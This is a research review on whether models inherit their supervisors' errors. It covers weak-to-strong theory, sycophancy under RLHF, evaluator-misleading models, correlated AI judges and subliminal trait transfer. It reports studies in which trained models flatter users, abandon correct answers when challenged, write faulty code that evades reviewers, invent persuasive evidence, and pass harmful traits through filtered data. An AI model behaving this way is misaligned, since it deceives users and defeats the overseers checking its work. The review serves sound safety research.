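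The theory calls the required property expansion. Roughly, any large group of correctly labelled examples must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones, where neighbours are examples that the student should treat alike, such as paraphrases. An expansion of c means that a group with half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least c/2 of the mislabelled ones. If α is the supervisor's error rate and the student always treats neighbours alike, then under some further conditions

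student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 1.5c)

A student that corrected every mistake would disagree with the supervisor at a rate of α, the supervisor's error rate. The bound on that student's error is α(2 − 1.5c), which is lower than α only if c is more than two-thirds. So this version of the theory can guarantee an improvement only when correct and incorrect labels are quite thoroughly mixed among similar examples.

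Lang and colleagues estimated expansion by having language models paraphrase the reviews, and compared it with the student's worst result in five training runs:

| Reviews that the rule labels | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, but on positive reviews it made more new mistakes than it corrected. The theory predicted this difference, although the estimate of expansion is only a heuristic and the experiment covered one dataset. The student also learned to judge reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

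The code reviewer's mistakes would be hard to correct in this way. If a programmer renames the variables or rearranges the lines in a program with the rounding fault, the fault remains and she approves the new version too. She therefore also wrongly approves most programs that closely resemble the ones she got wrong. A student could correct these mistakes only if it grouped the programs with others that she does mark as faulty.

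### A student may not copy every error it can represent

The geometric argument assumes unlimited labels. With fewer labels, a student can fail to copy errors that it could represent. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves this in an extreme case, where the strong student can represent its supervisor exactly and the supervisor's labels are barely better than coin flips. The student fits all of its training labels, yet its accuracy on new examples becomes almost perfect if it has enough of them and stays near 50% if it has too few.

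The student has many more features than training labels. Pretraining has made a small group of these features prominent, including the one that determines the right answer. The student can therefore learn the weak but consistent signal in the labels through the prominent features, and fit the mistakes with tiny adjustments to thousands of others. Statisticians call this benign overfitting because the adjustments have little effect on new examples.

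The result depends on the truth being prominent in the student's features and the errors being spread thinly. If pretraining instead made the supervisor's habits prominent, as it may for human supervisors, we would have no reason to expect the student to avoid the supervisor's errors.

Whether a student corrects its supervisor's errors also depends on how long it trains. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small neural network that learns from a linear supervisor, using artificial data that combine patterns of varying difficulty with noise. With plentiful data, the student corrects labels early in training, but further training can make it worse, much as Burns and colleagues observed in language models. With scarce data, overfitting can be harmless or harmful, depending on the number of examples.

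A student doesn't have to be more capable than its supervisor to correct the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes a model in which the student and supervisor have the same features and training method. The paper finds that the student's advantage appears at an intermediate number of labels. When the student has more features than the supervisor, whichever is scarcer, the labels or the student's features, filters out the supervisor's error. Adding more of the other only reduces the random variation in what the student learns.

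### Noise that the supervisor has learned

A supervisor trained on a small or noisy dataset will fit some of the noise. Its labels will then be consistently wrong on some inputs, even though the noise was random. Several theoretical papers examine whether a student can correct these errors.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. A higher penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise but also shrinks the signal. In their setup, the best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance times the ratio of features to training examples. With a variance of 0.5, 100 features and 200 examples, it is 0.25.

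If the supervisor's penalty was below 0.25, the supervisor learned too much noise, and a student can remove some of that noise if its own penalty is not too high. If the student has more features than labels, its penalty must not be too low either, and in some cases no value works. If the supervisor's penalty was 0.25 or higher, a student using the same kind of penalty can never outperform the supervisor.

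The result changes if pretraining has taught the student which features tend to matter, so that it penalises the others more heavily. Moniri and Hassani prove that such a student can outperform even a supervisor with the best ordinary penalty. People usually hope that large language models have a similar advantage, and already know enough about the task to tell which parts of the labels are plausible.

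The possible gains are large. A model's error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, a relationship called a scaling law. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can have a better exponent in this law than a poorly tuned supervisor. The student may reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error has stopped falling. But if the supervisor was optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the exponent. Earlier work on linear regression without a penalty found no improvement in the exponent.

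*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a supervisor limited by having too few features. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would reduce the student's about a hundredfold. No student in this type of network can improve on that scaling. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

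None of this restores what the supervisor left out altogether. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, the student can filter out the supervisor's noise in features that contribute little to the data. But if the supervisor's features miss part of the truth, this limits how well the student can perform, because matching the labels means discarding information that the student could have learned. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds, in a different framework, that training on a biased supervisor's labels does not converge to the truth, however many labels there are.

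The code reviewer has left something out in this sense, because her labels contain no sign that large numbers matter. A student could learn this only from elsewhere. Moniri and Hassani describe how that might happen in a simple neural network. The student learns the easy part of a task from its supervisor and keeps what it learned about the hard part in pretraining. This works in their model because the supervisor's labels contain no useful information about the hard part and the student takes only a single large training step on its features. Continued training on labels that contradict that earlier learning would be a harder test.

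### Shortcuts learned from unbalanced data

Some supervisors make errors because they rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. A classifier trained on images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may classify them by the background instead of the animal. It then makes mistakes mainly on a minority of examples, such as cows in deserts.

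Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, find that a student's gain depends on two minority shares. One is the share in the data that the supervisor learned from, and the other is the share in the new data that it labels for the student. In the simplest version of their theory, the student has unlimited labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the supervisor. In suitable units, the errors are then

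supervisor's error = p + M(test share − supervisor's share)²

student's error = 1 + M(student's share − supervisor's share)²

Here M measures how strongly the supervisor's features distinguish the two groups, and p, which is at least 2, how many extra features it uses to represent them. Suppose p is 2 and M is 20, the supervisor learned from data with a 40% minority, and the test data are evenly split:

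| Minority share in the student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The student does best when its data have the same mix as the supervisor's. With a 10% minority in its data, the student does worse than the supervisor, and more labels will not help. The supervisor's background-related errors are smallest, on average, on the mix it was trained on. On a different mix, they produce a consistent bias, which the student learns.

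Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with pairs of pretrained vision models. One dataset links bird types to land or water backgrounds, and another links age to gender in photographs of faces. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on the original, heavily skewed data, students trained on equally skewed data still improved on it, but the gains shrank as the students' data became more balanced.

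The second result is surprising because balancing a dataset is a common remedy for spurious correlations. But here the biased supervisor still labels the balanced data, so adding more cows in deserts adds more examples that it is likely to mislabel.

The researchers also trained the student a second time, using only the examples where it was most confident and a loss that penalises confident disagreement less heavily. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, this selection tended to remove minority examples, which brought the mix closer to the supervisor's. That may raise accuracy, but the student then learns from fewer of the cases its supervisor handled worst.

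### How far linear models are from language models

Most of these theorems describe a student whose features stay fixed while training adjusts a final linear layer. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes its internal features too, so a student that can't reproduce an error at the start of training may be able to later. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a linear model whose features describe how each weight affects the output can be a good approximation. It's much less clear that this approximation holds for long training runs or reinforcement learning.

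Some evidence suggests that the simpler models are informative. Burns and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated part of their main study with frozen language models and a trainable linear layer, although full fine-tuning gave better results. Liu and colleagues also trained only the final layer in their experiments.

Li and Cai's results require a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, so that training on a mix of two supervisors' labels gives the same mix of the two students' predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning violates this condition, and so does choosing the stopping point or learning rate separately for each set of labels. The exact split between inherited and discarded error also depends on using squared error, while language models usually train on cross-entropy. Li and Cai's experiments used only synthetic data.

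Human supervisors pose a further problem, because nobody has a list of their errors in terms of the student's features. Making one would require the correct answers and a good understanding of the student's representations. The experiments above used small models, artificial error patterns and a rule about two words as supervisors, all of which are much easier to describe than a person's misconceptions.

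## Do models trained on human feedback learn human mistakes?

There is fairly good evidence that human raters sometimes prefer an answer that confirms a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it. Reward models learn this preference, and training an assistant against them can make it more likely to agree with users. Researchers disagree about whether this supports the argument that supervisors' errors hold a model to their level, because that argument depends on errors the supervisors miss, and people can often notice flattery.

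### Answers that confirm a mistake

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction stating only that the claim seemed wrong, a correction with reasons, and a sycophantic reply arguing that the user was right. To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

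They then scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model had been trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. It gave the sycophantic reply a higher score than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, partly because a bare correction is so unhelpful. The sycophantic replies usually scored lower than corrections that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

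Human crowd-workers made the same mistake. In an earlier version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues report that the average worker preferred the sycophantic reply to the explained correction in over 35% of the hardest cases. Combining several workers' judgments helped. The workers were judging replies to other people's beliefs, so the replies didn't flatter them personally. They also had no internet access. Presumably they either shared the misconception or found the argument for it convincing, but the experiment can't show which.

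In another test, the reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies from an ordinary assistant. The researchers then repeated the test with a short exchange added to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This time, the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic replies. It could evidently tell truthful replies from sycophantic ones to some extent, but gave truth less weight unless the user asked for it.

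A harder version chose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always ranked truthful replies first would still have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, while the Claude 2 reward model chose one about 75% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one higher. Across all the misconceptions, asking for truth helped somewhat, but the result remained well short of the ideal judge's.

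### What raters reward overall

These tests used replies built to be persuasive, so they don't show how often ordinary ratings favour agreement. To find out, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, then used the descriptions to predict which response raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

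Agreement is often the right response, because many of the things users say are true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded the validity of users' claims as well as the agreeableness of the responses. In the table, each figure is the share of comparisons where the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable:

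| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. The last row varies most. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The results seem to depend a good deal on who rates the answers and what they think they are judging.

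This makes it hard to speak of a single human bias that every reward model inherits, but the datasets could still do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model the broader rule that agreement is rewarded. They graded existing labels without training models on them, so they did not test whether this happens.

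### How optimization amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training against a reward model makes agreement with false premises more common. They start from the usual objective in RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability for each response y is

new P(y) = old P(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

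Here r(y) is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the false premise and 0 for one that corrects it. The starting model agrees at a rate of E(A), where E is the average over its responses. The trained model agrees at a rate of E(A × e^(βr)) / Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

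change in agreement = [E(A × e^(βr)) − E(A) × E(e^(βr))] / Z

The expression in brackets is the covariance between agreement and e^(βr). Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to have higher values of e^(βr). If the starting model agrees with probability p, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting responses, the formula becomes

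change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false premise 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing response 1 point and every correction 0. Training raises agreement to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. The biased reward does little damage if the model almost never agrees to begin with. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with β = 1.

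When β is small, comparing average rewards is enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, which can reverse the direction. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing responses score 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Corrections have the higher average, so with β = 0.1 agreement falls from 20% to 19%. With β = 1 it rises to 37%, because training strongly favors the few agreeing responses that the reward model greatly overrates. A short trial run could therefore show agreement falling even if longer training would increase it.

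The difference in reward comes from how raters choose between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the log odds that they prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all such pairs. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, its average reward is higher for agreement whenever this bias is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the same holds as long as the bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

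A few blatant falsehoods that almost all raters reject can lead a reward model to score corrections above agreement, even if raters mildly prefer agreement in most pairs. If raters favour agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log odds of favouring agreement are about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this.

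### Does the reward gap predict what models do?

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

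The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling more responses made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and more truthful on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false premise. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting rate is

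λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. In the example where training doubled the rate of agreement to 40%, a penalty of 1 point would keep it at 20%. The proof shows that this changes the trained model as little as possible while meeting the constraint. It does nothing about the 20% that was there before. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

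To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to know which premises are false. If they share the user's misconception, they won't penalize agreement with it. The method can therefore correct a bias that the developers know about, but not their own mistaken beliefs.

### Wrong work that evaluators approve

The code reviewer from the earlier example never tests large numbers, but she has no false belief about them and would mark a program as faulty if somebody showed her a failing case. A rater who thinks the sun looks yellow from space would approve that wrong answer even with unlimited time. A model trained on this rater's feedback can learn the false belief. Training on the code reviewer's ratings can instead teach a model to write programs whose faults she won't find.

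Wen and colleagues studied missed faults of this kind with paid evaluators and two tasks:

- In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
- In APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge the program, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

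Evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions in each task, from before and after RLHF. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, a rule they chose to resemble the evaluators' habits. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the questions, and about 34 tests per problem determined whether the programs were correct.

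| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. Approval rose mainly because evaluators accepted more wrong answers, even though they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more thoroughly.

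The faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after it passed 27%, but only the later one passed all of the evaluator's tests. On the reading questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

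When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This run serves the same purpose as the ceiling model in the weak-to-strong experiments. It suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The reading experiments have a serious weakness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) shows from the code that the reward models never received the passage. The model being trained received only the passage's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

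Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward rose with it. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check long sources. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model with these changes.

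The reading results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF when the model and the reward model have the facts they need. They aren't a clear case of supervisor imitation either, since the student mostly couldn't have known the right answers. The programming result is better evidence, since the reward had a blind spot modelled on real evaluators, and the model's programs got past real evaluators because of it. But the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the size of that effect is unknown.

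### When a person challenges a correct answer

People also supervise models during a conversation by objecting to an answer and asking for another. This works badly if the model gives up correct answers. When Sharma and colleagues told five assistants "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", each sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

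*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) measured how often user objections help and how often they do harm. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. In one condition, a user then said the model was wrong and asserted the opposite verdict.

The models changed their answers in 15–34% of trials, depending on the model. On average, they went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. When they were only asked to reconsider, without being given a contrary verdict, they changed 4–11% of answers.

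Jittham reports that average accuracy fell by 6.3 points, to 54.2%. The models' changes of answer imply a fall of about 13 points on this two-option task, so the figures agree only if the models' first answers were more accurate in this condition than in the baseline. Accuracy fell on either figure. People do little better than guessing on this task and the models began at about 60%, so it was not unreasonable for the models to give some weight to a second opinion. All six models are now old.

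If a model treated a user's objection as evidence, it would give up its uncertain answers first. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested this by measuring how strongly each model favoured its answers before any objection. When the user named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up answers they had strongly favoured about as often as those they had weakly favoured. That looks more like a learned habit of complying than a response to evidence.

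A model that defers to a mistaken reviewer has much the same effect on oversight as one that has learned the reviewer's mistake. If the model finds a fault in a program but withdraws the finding when the reviewer objects, the reviewer's wrong verdict stands. If developers later train on the revised transcript, the mistake also becomes a label. This kind of deference is at least easy to test for, because the correct answer appears in the conversation before the model withdraws it.

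### How much of this comes from human feedback?

Some of this behaviour exists before anyone trains the model on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage between pretraining and preference training, teaches a model to reproduce example answers. The table gives the range across the three families:

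| | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered sycophancy in another four and left one unchanged. The high rates in the first row are consistent with the finding that pretrained models rarely drop an answer when a user merely objects, because the users in this test also gave reasons and cited sources.

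Pretrained models may agree with a stated view simply because they learn to continue text, and a passage that expresses a view usually continues with more of the same. The rise in agreement during supervised fine-tuning needs another explanation. Yang and colleagues point to the developers' choice of example answers, which is also a form of supervision. Their results suggest that preference ratings are not the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they don't show that the models learned it without supervisors.

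Context can increase sycophancy without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. A finished product's high sycophancy score may therefore result from its memory features as well as its training.

Some forms of sycophancy also decline under optimization. Using the ordinary Claude 2 reward model to choose among more replies made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But Sharma and colleagues found that repeating users' mistakes and giving biased feedback became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The condition Shapira and colleagues derived allows both outcomes, since training should reduce agreement wherever the reward model favours corrections. Claude 2 remained sycophantic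 after training, whereas a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

Another objection is that even if raters cause some sycophancy, this tells us little about a ceiling. People can recognise flattery when they look for it, and developers can tell raters to mark it down, show them examples and check their work. In April 2025, as Jittham recounts, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it agreed with them too much. Human feedback imposes a lasting limit only where raters can't identify the bad answer even with help.

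### Errors that nobody notices

The reply to this objection is that errors no overseer notices would produce no complaints. Sycophancy tests would miss them too, because those tests rely on claims that somebody knows to be false. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, and a falling sycophancy score is weak evidence that models are making fewer of the mistakes nobody has noticed.

The amplification formula applies to these mistakes too, because A can stand for any property of a response, including a fault that raters overlook. The code reviewer, for example, approves 80% of correct but clumsy programs and 95% of tidy programs with the rounding fault. Suppose 10% of a model's programs have the fault and the rest are correct but clumsy. If the reward is her rate of approval and β is 10, training raises the share of faulty programs to 33%. Her approval rate rises from 81.5% to 85%, so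 she would conclude from her records that the model had improved, even though the share of correct programs has fallen from 90% to 67%.

This reply isn't evidence, because we would also see no errors if the models hadn't learned any. Testing it requires experimenters who know something that the evaluators don't. This was true for the hard misconceptions and the APPS programs, and in both cases people approved answers that the experimenters knew were wrong. But those evaluators lacked time or reference material, and other people had already worked out the correct answers. The experiments show that training can exploit the limits of hurried or poorly informed raters, but not how often it exploits errors that careful experts share.

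Tools may not find such errors either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, this approach had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the faulty programs that emerged from RLHF, even after the team tried to improve it. Developers who test their detectors only on faults they planted could easily overestimate how many unplanted faults the detectors would catch.

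## Does replacing human supervisors with AI remove the problem?

AI supervisors can avoid many mistakes that people make because they lack time or knowledge. A model could run hundreds of tests on a program, for example, where a hurried reviewer runs two or three. Models also cost much less than experts, and developers already train on their judgments, as Anthropic did for part of Claude 2's reward model. But AI supervisors also make systematic errors, and different models often make the same ones. A newer model or a panel of models may therefore correct fewer errors than its accuracy suggests.

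### A chain of small steps

The most ambitious plan is a chain of supervisors. People would align a model slightly more capable than they are, that model would supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on. No supervisor would have to judge a student far beyond its own level.

Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles to test what alignment researchers call bootstrapping. A small model labelled puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger model. Each chain had two intermediate model sizes between the first supervisor and the final student.

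Chess was a promising case for the chain because direct training had worked well there only when the gap between supervisor and student was small. With the chain, accuracy kept rising as the final student grew, and the largest students gained most.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising. A larger gap between supervisor and student had not reduced the performance gap recovered (PGR) on those tasks, so there was little to gain by dividing the gap into steps. They conclude that this simple form of bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

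### How a mistake survives every step

A chain of models can correct a mistake only if some model in it disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose an AI code reviewer misjudges 300 of 1,000 programs. More capable models tend to notice the problem in 200 of them, and each new model corrects half of the mistakes of this kind that its supervisor taught it. The other 100 programs have the rounding fault, and every model learns to approve them.

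| | First supervisor | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that later models tend to correct | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Mistakes that every model shares | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Agreement with previous model | – | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |

Accuracy improves at every step but can never pass 90%. Developers without the correct answers would see only the last row, where each model agrees more closely with the one before. The rising agreement would look like convergence on the truth, and the figures would be the same if every model had correctly judged the 100 programs with the rounding fault.

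These figures are invented and assume that no step introduces new mistakes. The geometric results for linear models support the same conclusion, because an error that every student in the chain can represent would pass through each step in full. How much a real chain can correct depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

### Similar models gain less from each other

Goel and colleagues tested whether overlapping errors limit what a student gains. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they used CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement, to measure how similar each student was to its supervisor.

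The more similar the two models were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this probably reflects the gap in accuracy between them, because a student that is much less accurate than its supervisor has more to gain and will also give less similar answers. Controlling for that gap weakens the correlation to −0.35. Similarity accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation in gains, but the relationship is statistically significant.

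Averaged over the 180 training runs, the accuracies were:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 0.46, or 0.33 if the higher estimate is the true ceiling. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes that it could have avoided. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned things from its supervisor that training on correct answers did not bring out.

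Bootstrapping in small steps pairs models of similar ability. If such models also make similar mistakes, each step will correct few of them, though the chess results show that small steps can still help. A chain might work best with models that are close in ability but wrong about different questions, but such models may be hard to find.

### Judges that approve their own mistakes

Developers also use models as judges to score other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had 39 models write free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions. Nine judges then marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

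All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and score averaged 0.84. More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

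A judge without an answer key will tend to accept the answer it would have given, even when that answer is wrong. Having a different model grade the work therefore removes only part of the bias, because a judge with the same misconception will approve the same wrong answers. A student trained on the judge's scores can raise its reward by adopting the judge's misconceptions.

More capable judges make fewer mistakes, but other models may be more likely to share those mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 public models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on two broad sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

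Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Using a different architecture did not seem to make models much more diverse. The researchers do not know what causes the trend. They stress that their results on judging and training are correlations, since testing causation would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. The models they studied are now old, so the trend may not have continued, but more recent research on panels of judges still finds a large overlap in errors.

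### How many votes is a panel worth?

If one judge has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much this helps when k judges have correlated biases:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' biases. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the effective number of independent judges falls from the size of the whole panel to one. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones.

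The same twelve judges would still cancel most of their random errors, reducing that noise to 29% of one judge's. The panel's verdicts would become more consistent but hardly less biased. A panel could therefore make the labels more accurate and still leave errors that are almost all systematic. This is a problem for training because a student can learn the right answers despite random errors but tends to copy systematic ones.

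Arbuzov's model is theoretical, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlated in a real panel of nine AI judges. The correlation between any two judges averaged 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. By the formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

The effective number of votes is an average over all items, and the panel did much worse on some of them. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No method of counting votes could recover the right answer to those items. In about half of the errors on them, judges saw a contradiction where there was none. A student trained on the panel's verdicts could easily learn such a regular error.

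Mixing different kinds of judge has limited benefit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges built on open models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. The researchers had predicted that errors would correlate more strongly within a model family or prompt style than across them. But model family, prompt style and training seed offered no simple explanation for the shared errors, and varying them did not remove the overlap. One dataset showed a clear family effect, but the ten judges still provided only as much evidence there as 3.36 independent ones.

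### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, anyone who knows the right answers can see the supervisor's mistakes in its labels. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never received the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

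Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on that teacher's number lists also began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists.

The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, apparently because both started from the same parameters. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message about owls that any capable model could read.

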